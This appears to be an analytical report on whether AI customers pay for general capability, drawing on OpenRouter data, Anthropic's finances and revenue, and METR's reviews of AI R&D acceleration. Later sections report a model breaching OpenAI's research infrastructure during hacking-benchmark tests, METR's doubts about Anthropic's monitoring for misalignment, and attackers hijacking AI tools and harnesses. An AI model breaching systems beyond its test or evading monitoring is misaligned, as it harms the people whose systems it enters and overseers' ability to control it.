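Much of the public evidence comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where customers can switch between hundreds of models by changing one line of code. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) compared prices there with the models' overall scores from Artificial Analysis. Each additional point on the 100-point scale was associated with a price about 4% higher, but the score alone explained only 10% of the variation in prices. Models with nearly the same score could differ in price by a factor of up to 100.

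Sellers set those prices, so a better test is what customers buy. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) gave each model version a single capability score and compared it with weekly use on OpenRouter, controlling for price, speed, developer and other features. A version one standard deviation more capable had about 15 times the market share. Replacing that score with the ECI, which draws on different benchmarks, changed the underlying coefficient by at most 11%.

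How much capability matters depends on the work. The table converts their estimates for five uses into multiples of market share.

| Use | Share multiplied by, per standard deviation of capability | Time for a leading version to lose half its share |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 21 | 9 weeks |
| Role-play | 9 | 29 weeks |
| Science | 6 | 15 weeks |
| Law | 5 | 22 weeks |
| Trivia | 1.7 (could be chance) | 37 weeks |

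These figures are strong evidence that an overall score predicts demand, but they don't prove that buyers want general capability itself. Developers often improve reliability and tool use at the same time as benchmark scores, and Zhang and colleagues can't fully separate their effects on demand. The effect has also weakened. Across all uses, the multiple fell from about 24 before May 2025 to 13 afterwards, as customers concentrated on a few leading models of similar capability.

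Most customers don't buy the most capable model. In December 2025 the best model scored above 70, but about 90% of OpenRouter's tokens went to models that scored 60 or less. Models used for programming had an average score of 51, and those used for translation averaged 32. Simple work apparently doesn't require the most capable model.

The level of capability that customers consider good enough may be rising, though. The lowest price for a model at GPT-4's level fell about a thousandfold in two years, and customers spent the savings on better models. In 2025, the average price they paid per token stayed roughly constant while the median score of the models they used rose from 30 to 44.

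### The discount on open-weight models

Open-weight models cost almost 90% less than closed models with the same score. Yet Demirer and colleagues found that open-weight models' share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, then fell back to 25% by December. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), written by employees of OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, put the share at about a third in late 2025. In July 2026 the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen alone accounted for 25% of OpenRouter's use, according to the technology analyst Evans (2026), who considers its customers a badly skewed sample.

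Token shares exaggerate how much money open-weight models earn. If they supplied 30% of tokens at a tenth of the closed models' price, they would collect

(0.3 × 0.1) / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 1) ≈ 4%

of the revenue.

In *Tokens Aren't Fungible*, the commentator whoisnnamdi concludes from open-weight models' low share that customers care about far more than intelligence. Demirer and colleagues offer two explanations for the low share. Customers may worry about privacy, brand or support, which would fit whoisnnamdi's conclusion. Or the benchmarks may overrate open-weight models, in which case customers could be paying for general capability that the benchmarks don't measure. The usage data can't distinguish between these explanations.

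Scientists use open-weight models partly because other researchers can inspect the model and repeat the work. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) found that 44% of 2026 papers using a single family of models used an open-weight one. Chinese models drove the recent growth in open-weight use, while use of the Western families Llama and Mistral fell. Researchers at Chinese institutions had 2.23 times the odds of using an open-weight model, so the choice depended on the institution as well as the model's abilities.

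### How quickly an older model loses its share

Zhang and colleagues found that a leading version of an AI model loses half its share of OpenRouter's revenue within about 12 weeks of its launch period and retains about 4% of that share after a year. Developers rarely respond by cutting the old version's price. List prices changed in 3.5% of weekly observations, and for widely used models they went up as often as down.

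Revenue from leading versions fell less sharply than their share did. OpenRouter's revenue grew about twelvefold during a typical leading version's first year, so the median version still on sale at the end of that year earned only 8% less than just after launch. Few developers' total sales grew that fast. If OpenRouter's revenue had grown only as fast as the largest developers' revenue, the same loss of share would have cut the median version's earnings by 67% to 78%.

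The two research groups disagree about which models gain the share that older ones lose. Demirer and colleagues examined the 20 days before and after several major releases. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by nearly as much as use of the new model rose, while use of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash hardly fell. Zhang and colleagues followed model versions for a year and attributed about four-fifths of the lost share to newer models from rival developers.

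Both could be right, because in a market growing this fast a model can lose share without losing customers if new work goes to a rival. The four-fifths figure also depends on the assumption that models at least 26 weeks old don't become less appealing in themselves. When Zhang and colleagues raised that age to 52 weeks, the portion attributed to rivals fell to 53%.

### Whether models are becoming a commodity

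Evans's description of the AI business suggests that AI models are a commodity, a good whose buyers don't care who made it, such as copper. In July 2026 OpenAI's new models roughly matched Anthropic's Fable, after Anthropic had led for a couple of weeks. Evans writes that the top few laboratories overtake each other every month or two, and that none has a lasting lead or a clear way to get one. He sees no obvious barrier to new competitors except money. SpaceX and Meta both fell behind in 2025, then spent enough to compete again.

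In June 2026 Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst quoted by Willison (2026), argued that developers recover a significant part of a model's enormous training cost in the few months after its release. He said profit margins shrink once competitors catch up, so every week of delay to a release is expensive. If he is right, customers pay well for a model while it is the most capable one available.

The two readings agree that leads are short but differ over whether a short lead is worth much, and OpenRouter's prices fit Ball's reading better. A model from 2024 has lost nearly all its market share although it works exactly as it did before, whereas copper from 2024 sells for the same price as copper from this year. Some customers must have left to save money, since the price of a given level of capability falls by about 71% a year. But if that had been the main reason, the average price paid would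 have fallen about as fast, rather than by 17% a year.

Ball's account needs two qualifications. An old model can keep earning money for more than a few months while the market is growing quickly. A developer's position also lasts longer than any one model. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the capability a developer carries into its next versions loses 39% to 50% of its value a year, while a single version loses 96%.

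Different readings may also apply to different customers. *How should AI be priced?*, a Toulouse School of Economics paper, models a market in which people with low-value uses move to cheap open-weight models while those with high-value uses stay with premium ones. The premium developer then cuts prices mainly for customers in the middle.

Rao argues in *Commodity Intelligence* that the models mostly package widely available knowledge, and that people confuse "general" in that sense with intelligence that can do anything. This explains why several companies can build similar chatbots from similar text, but not why customers pay more for one of them. A client will pay more for an accountant who applies the tax code correctly than for one who has read the same code but misapplies it.

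### Anthropic's revenue as a test

Anthropic's revenue includes spending by the large companies that OpenRouter mostly misses. That revenue was running at $47 billion a year in May 2026, according to Fortune (2026). *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, about 12 times the figure a year earlier. But quarterly growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. The increase in dollars also fell, from about $6.8 billion to $5.4 billion, so the larger base doesn't fully explain the slowdown.

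Falling prices accounted for only a small part of the slowdown. If models had become a commodity, prices should explain much more of it. Anthropic said that contractual discounts and lower prices on new versions reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. Without them, and with the same usage, revenue would have grown by about 52% instead of 47%.

Anthropic's falling profits don't establish that AI models are a commodity, because its margins shrank largely from higher computing costs rather than from customers going elsewhere. The company went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. It also recorded $2 billion in charges for matching employees' donations. Its adjusted margin, which excludes those charges and stock-based pay, fell from 19% to 15%.

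The timing of the slowdown fits Evans's account, since OpenAI caught up early in the quarter, but one quarter is too little to establish a cause. The Information's *Did Anthropic Miss Its Peak IPO Moment?* treats the slower growth as a likely limit on Anthropic's stock market value, while Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter.

Customers may also stay for reasons other than capability. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) argues that Anthropic's real protection against competitors is Claude Code, its programming agent, which companies have built into their software pipelines and compliance rules. It estimates that a benchmark lead has a half-life of six to 12 months, while switching remains difficult. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us* notes that older models often keep users after a better one appears, even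 on OpenRouter, where switching is easy. Anthropic still had to win its customers, however, and revenue figures can't show how many it won with a more capable model.

### Claims about cheaper specialised models

Many companies say they are moving away from the largest general models. In *Insiders say the future of AI will be smaller and cheaper* (Edwards, 2025), Babak Hodjat, chief AI officer at the consulting company Cognizant, says a model is "sufficient" once it can follow instructions in a limited field, use tools and communicate with other agents. Mozilla runs small models on users' own devices for features such as summaries and translation. Microsoft says its specialised image model cuts computing costs by up to 84% compared with OpenAI's, and it wants interchangeable models to avoid depending on one supplier. In *Microsoft AI bets on cheap specialist models instead of chasing the frontier*,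 Kobsik (2026) doubts that Microsoft's small models can match the performance of the OpenAI models they partly replace.

Most of these people sell smaller models or products built on them. Evans reports that Microsoft is starting to use its own models in Excel and Outlook, which is better evidence because worse features would hurt Microsoft's own business. But a company can also accept slightly worse results to save money.

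Usage data give limited support to claims that companies rely on many specialized models. Not Diamond, a start-up that sells software for choosing between models, observed that 85% of companies using AI use more than one model. In Microsoft's Azure records up to June 2025, Demirer and colleagues found that more than half of firms used only one in a given month. Most of the others used a single model for over 90% of their work. Azure offered a limited selection, and some firms surely bought other models elsewhere, but the typical customer wasn't using a different specialized model for every task.

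The clearest measured success for a cheaper, narrower product was xAI's Grok Code Fast 1, a fast coding model released in August 2025. It displaced Anthropic's models as programmers' favourite on OpenRouter and took a substantial share of the whole market. This suggests that low price and high speed can make up for lower test scores even in programming, where capability matters most.

Fine-tuned models have a smaller presence on the marketplace. Since mid-2024, the share of OpenRouter's tokens that Zhang and colleagues could not match to a benchmarked model has been between 3% and 19%. Most of these tokens come from community fine-tunes and small models without benchmark scores, which limits how much of the market those fine-tunes could hold. Private systems like Bridgewater's document filter don't appear in marketplace data, and nobody has published a count of them.

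### Productivity, investment and jobs

Surveys of firms can include private systems too, but their estimates of how many firms use AI vary widely. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports on a Census Bureau survey from November 2025 to January 2026, in which 18% of American firms used AI, 57% of them in three or fewer business functions. Barrero, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, put adoption at 69% in their own survey, and the Atlanta Fed (2026) put it at 78% for the United States. Babina (2026), in *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact*, warns that different datasets measure different things. Weighting also affects the results, and the Census figure rises to 32% when larger employers count for more.

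Executives in those surveys reported little effect from AI on productivity or employment so far. American executives expected it to raise productivity by 2.25% and reduce headcount by 1.2% over the following three years.

AI has a more visible effect on investment than on productivity. Zhang and colleagues cite plans by the four largest American cloud companies to invest about $325 billion in 2025, mostly in hardware, and forecasts of more than $500 billion for 2026. Building a data centre adds to output even if nobody ever uses the models inside it, so investment reflects what companies expect AI to earn. Productivity figures are needed to see what AI has already helped people produce.

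Bond investors seemed to expect less impact from AI, at least until September 2025. In standard economic models, long-term interest rates rise when AI becomes more likely to transform the economy or cause a catastrophe, because people have less reason to save. But MIT FutureTech describes research by Maryam Farboodi and Isaiah Andrews that found long-term bond yields consistently fell after major model releases.

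Early data on hiring don't show the decline in headcount that executives expect. Evans cites figures from the payments company Ramp showing more hiring at firms that adopt AI, and from the job site Indeed showing a surge in software development jobs since summer 2025, though from a low base. Firms that adopt AI may have been growing faster anyway, so these figures can't show that AI created the jobs.

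### Why these figures can't isolate general capability

Output depends on how much work people do with AI as well as on how good the AI is. Suppose, as an invented example, that people use AI for 2% of all work and that it raises output on that work by 30%. The total gain is

0.02 × 0.30 = 0.6%

If people use AI for 2% of work and it raises output there by 30%, total output rises by 0.6%. That gain doubles to 1.2% if people use the same model for 4% of work, or if a better model raises output by 60% on the original 2%. National statistics would look the same in both cases. Even the increase in use might depend on capability, because people may have doubled their use after the model became good enough to trust.

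Company revenue has the same problem, because a new release usually changes price, speed and software as well as raising scores, and nobody sees what the company would have earned from the same product with a weaker model. Developing applications adds another delay between capability and sales. Demirer and his co-authors write, in a later version of their study quoted in *KI ist anders*, that most of the applications that turn models into usable products "remain in their infancy".

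Demirer and colleagues say that the ideal way to measure how customers switch would be to give a randomly chosen group of them access to a new model. A large employer could run a similar experiment by giving a randomly chosen half of its teams each new model six months late, while keeping software, training and budgets the same for all teams. The difference in output between the two halves would measure the newer model's value to that employer.

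## What incidents, risk reports and the pace of AI research show

Evidence about the danger of new AI models has to come from past attacks and from judgements about harm that hasn't happened, because nobody can run a randomized experiment in which some criminals get the models and others don't.

### AI-assisted attacks in 2026

On November 24, 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that attackers take a harness that security professionals built to test defences and connect it to a cheap open model or to model access bought from illegal resellers. The most prominent harness, Artex, was reportedly behind an intrusion at the European Commission in October. The FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups both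 use it.

The NCSC found that the weaknesses the attackers exploit are not new. It wrote that the tools give a typical attacker no new capability, but also that they contribute to "an uplift in capability". These statements are consistent if the main change is in speed and quantity. An AI agent works faster than a person, searches exhaustively and costs little to run, so it can take minutes to find a forgotten key that might otherwise have gone unnoticed for years.

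The number of people with access to a model can matter more than how good the model is. In a hypothetical example, 100 people use a very strong model to attack 50 organisations each, with a 20% success rate, and break into 1,000. If 10,000 people make 50 attempts each using a much weaker model with a 2% success rate, they break into 10,000. Even with a perfect model, the smaller group would break into only 5,000. But a model with no hacking skill would add nothing however many people had it, so access matters only once a model is good enough to help.

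The models that were good enough for attackers in September may have been well below the frontier. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which roughly matched Mythos 5 on three test networks, didn't have open weights until November, so attackers running open models in September must have used others. But the resellers may sell access to leading closed models, and it isn't clear how many attacks relied on resellers.

It is also hard to tell how much total crime has grown. On November 3, Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that companies were finding far more flaws in their software, but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. Some attackers may simply have replaced their old tools with AI. Figures from Japan suggest that break-ins also increased. According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026), the country's privacy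 regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. Many of these breaches probably involved AI.

The current attacks are noisy and easy to detect, and the NCSC says good security practice would prevent nearly all those it has seen. Attacks using more capable models could be harder to detect and prevent. On December 1, in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), the NCSC warned that progress in frontier AI changes the risk for all organisations. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) traces the warning to the two OpenAI models that had taken over the AI Security Institute's hardest test network. The autumn attacks are therefore good evidence of what many attackers can do with cheap, adequate models, but weak evidence that stronger models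 would add little.

### The Binance theft

In late October hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). Futurism's report on Binance's investigation describes months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal argues that the hijacked tool, which belonged to Binance, was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI.

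If Segal is right, the theft is little evidence of how skilled the attackers' models were. It fits Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between capability and power, because whoever hijacks a tool gains the access its owner gave it. General capability may still have contributed indirectly, if Binance gave the tool that access because the tool worked well.

The theft also shows why counting attacks is a poor way to measure harm. If an ordinary AI-assisted break-in cost its victim $100,000, 63,000 of them would equal the Binance loss. Any estimate of the harm AI has caused therefore depends heavily on how much of this one theft people attribute to AI.

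### Low risk because of limited ability

People planned the Binance theft. Loss of control over an AI system has so far produced only smaller incidents. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) links to one of these, a July breach of OpenAI's own research infrastructure during tests on the hacking benchmark ExploitGym. OpenAI lists it among its misalignment reports.

Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. In its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October, METR tentatively agreed, but attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led METR to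 think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

A simple formula shows why the reason matters:

chance of catastrophe = chance that a model tries × chance that it succeeds if it tries

METR agrees mostly because the model would be unlikely to succeed if it tried. Suppose, for illustration, that a model has a 10% chance of trying and a one in 1,000 chance of succeeding, so the risk is one in 10,000. If a more capable successor has a 10% chance of succeeding, the risk rises to one in 100, although its goals are no worse. Safety that depends on limited ability will disappear as models improve, unless developers get better at alignment or at stopping a model that tries. This is some of the best evidence that general capability still matters for danger, although a model with a low score on an overall index could still have one dangerous skill.

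METR had relied on models' limited ability in an earlier risk judgment. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 and weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. It agreed with the conclusion but thought Anthropic's evidence was inadequate. The company had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". Later evidence that the model couldn't do research in key fields persuaded METR.

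By November METR was less comfortable. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it again judged that catastrophic risk had been low, this time for the models of July 15, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

### How capability could speed up AI research

The worry is that better models help researchers build even better ones. Cunningham and colleagues calculated when this process would sustain itself. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in its study of Anthropic, asks how much help researchers must already be getting if progress has doubled.

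Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, treats progress as the combined effect of more training compute and more efficient algorithms. If algorithms used to supply a share s of progress, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, then doubling total progress requires algorithms to improve

(1 + s) / s

times as fast. That is 3 times if s is a half and 2.5 times if s is two-thirds, which matches Cotra's range.

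Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labour and experimental compute are equally important, the speed of discovery in Cotra's model is proportional to the square root of labour, so tripling the speed takes nine times as much labour. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra estimates that AI must have multiplied researchers' labour by 4 to 9 when progress first doubled, and by perhaps 10 now, because easy discoveries run out. Anthropic staff informally report a multiplier of about 12.

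Staff reports are weak confirmation, since METR had warned in May that people rarely give well-calibrated answers to such questions. The square root is also an assumption. If labour and experiments substituted for each other as poorly as in the earlier example, with an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited labour could at most double the speed of discovery. Algorithms could then improve three times as fast only with extra experimental compute, so either experiments are a weaker bottleneck than that or something besides AI labour is also contributing to the acceleration.

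Cotra says that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check the assumption the extrapolation most depends on.

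### Anthropic's capability trend line

Anthropic looks for acceleration in AI progress with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, called AECI. It fits one straight line to the scores of older models and another to those of newer ones, then compares the slopes. Under its safety policy, progress counts as dramatically accelerated if Anthropic observes or expects twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and if AI is a plausible cause.

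In August Anthropic said publicly that the speed-up had not reached a factor of 2. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version of the report was just below 2, and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. On November 10 Anthropic said in its amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones.

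METR staff spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the estimates behind that conclusion. The last row of the table comes from dprkay, who redrew METR's chart.

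| Method | Later rate of progress divided by earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate from AECI | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's alternative ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR's estimate with all developers' models | 1.4 |
| dprkay's fits with a single jump and a new slope | 1.6 to 1.7 |

METR suggests that the estimate falls to 1.4 either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are. All these ratios also depend on the assumption that a point on the index means the same at every level, which Lewis disputes.

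In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this substantially uncertain. METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR took no payment for the work, which makes its judgement more credible, but readers can't work out how it reached the 80%.

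### Other explanations for the faster trend

A one-time jump in scores can look like a lasting acceleration. Suppose scores had been rising by 15 points a year. A much larger model then adds 6 points at once, and scores rise by another 24 points over the following year. The total gain of 30 points is twice the old yearly gain, but the lasting rate is only 1.6 times the old one. dprkay thinks something similar happened with Mythos Preview, and that progress accelerated further after Anthropic began using the model internally. METR rejects the idea that there was only a jump, and is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration.

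Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone who looked only at public models could see a single step at Mythos and no other change in the rate of progress. Adding the newest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made that interpretation much harder to defend.

The blogger nostalgebraist raises a more serious challenge in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models arrived and coding agents were still too weak to be the cause. Anthropic's models did so only in late 2025. nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's later speedup shouldn't also be attributed to large-scale reinforcement learning.

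METR thinks factors other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. dprkay notes that one of the Anthropic researchers METR quotes names hiring as the biggest factor, and another favours a non-AI factor that Anthropic redacted. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's progress should settle at its new, faster rate, as OpenAI's did. If AI is causing the acceleration and the effect compounds, Anthropic's progress should keep accelerating and other companies should accelerate again. dprkay suspects the ratio was nearer 1.5 for much of 2026 and reached 2 only recently, but warns that the uncertainty is large enough that the pattern could be noise.

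### Time horizons

METR's time horizons are measured in hours rather than in arbitrary units like AECI's. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months on tasks that mostly involve software. In March 2025, the best model's horizon at a 50% success rate was about an hour. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

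A 50% success rate is too low for most unsupervised work. If a model's chance of failure is the same for every hour of human work in a task, the longest task it can do with probability p is

27 hours × log(p) / log(0.5)

which gives 8.7 hours at 80% reliability, 4.1 hours at 90% and 23 minutes at 99%. Real failures don't follow this rule exactly, but Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* also expects much shorter horizons at high reliability. With a good harness and a budget similar to a person's pay, it tentatively puts the 50% horizon for easily checked software tasks at between a month and several years.

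The growth rate of AI time horizons is better established than their length in hours. For the January version of its tests, METR (2026) measured how long people take on only five of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that uncertainty about human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time by less than 10%. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are.

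That uncertainty is far too small to explain the gap between benchmarks and everyday research. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from ECI scores with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. This is a strong reason not to read 27 hours as three days of any researcher's work. It is weaker evidence against METR's measurements, because Naam tests extrapolations from another index and the companies' tasks are messier than METR's.

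### Whether the gains are general

Progress in software skills could accelerate while most other abilities keep improving at the old rate. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizons and a mathematics index. All three concentrate on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and developers can easily apply reinforcement learning. The fourth, WeirdML, which gives a model five attempts at an unusual programming task without outside tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI notes that it could have missed an acceleration because it had only about a year of earlier WeirdML data.

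METR has begun to test judgement directly. Its staff asked models to design new AI evaluations and considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. These results show a weakness in judgement, although Kinniment and colleagues find that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score.

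Reed predicted this pattern when he argued that automated research would mostly improve skills that a laboratory can measure. Some of those skills, such as hacking and parts of AI research, are dangerous and could improve quickly while models remain poor at running a company. In that case, judging models by their general capability would understate the danger from those skills and overstate the likely economic effect.

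AI's poor judgement could also slow AI research. If choosing questions and interpreting results took a third of a researcher's time, and AI did everything else instantly, the researcher could work at most three times as fast. To work ten times as fast, the researcher could spend no more than a tenth of the time the whole job used to take on these judgements. Cotra's estimate is therefore hard to reconcile with METR's unusable evaluation designs, unless judgement was always a small part of the job or Anthropic's internal models are already much better at it than public ones.
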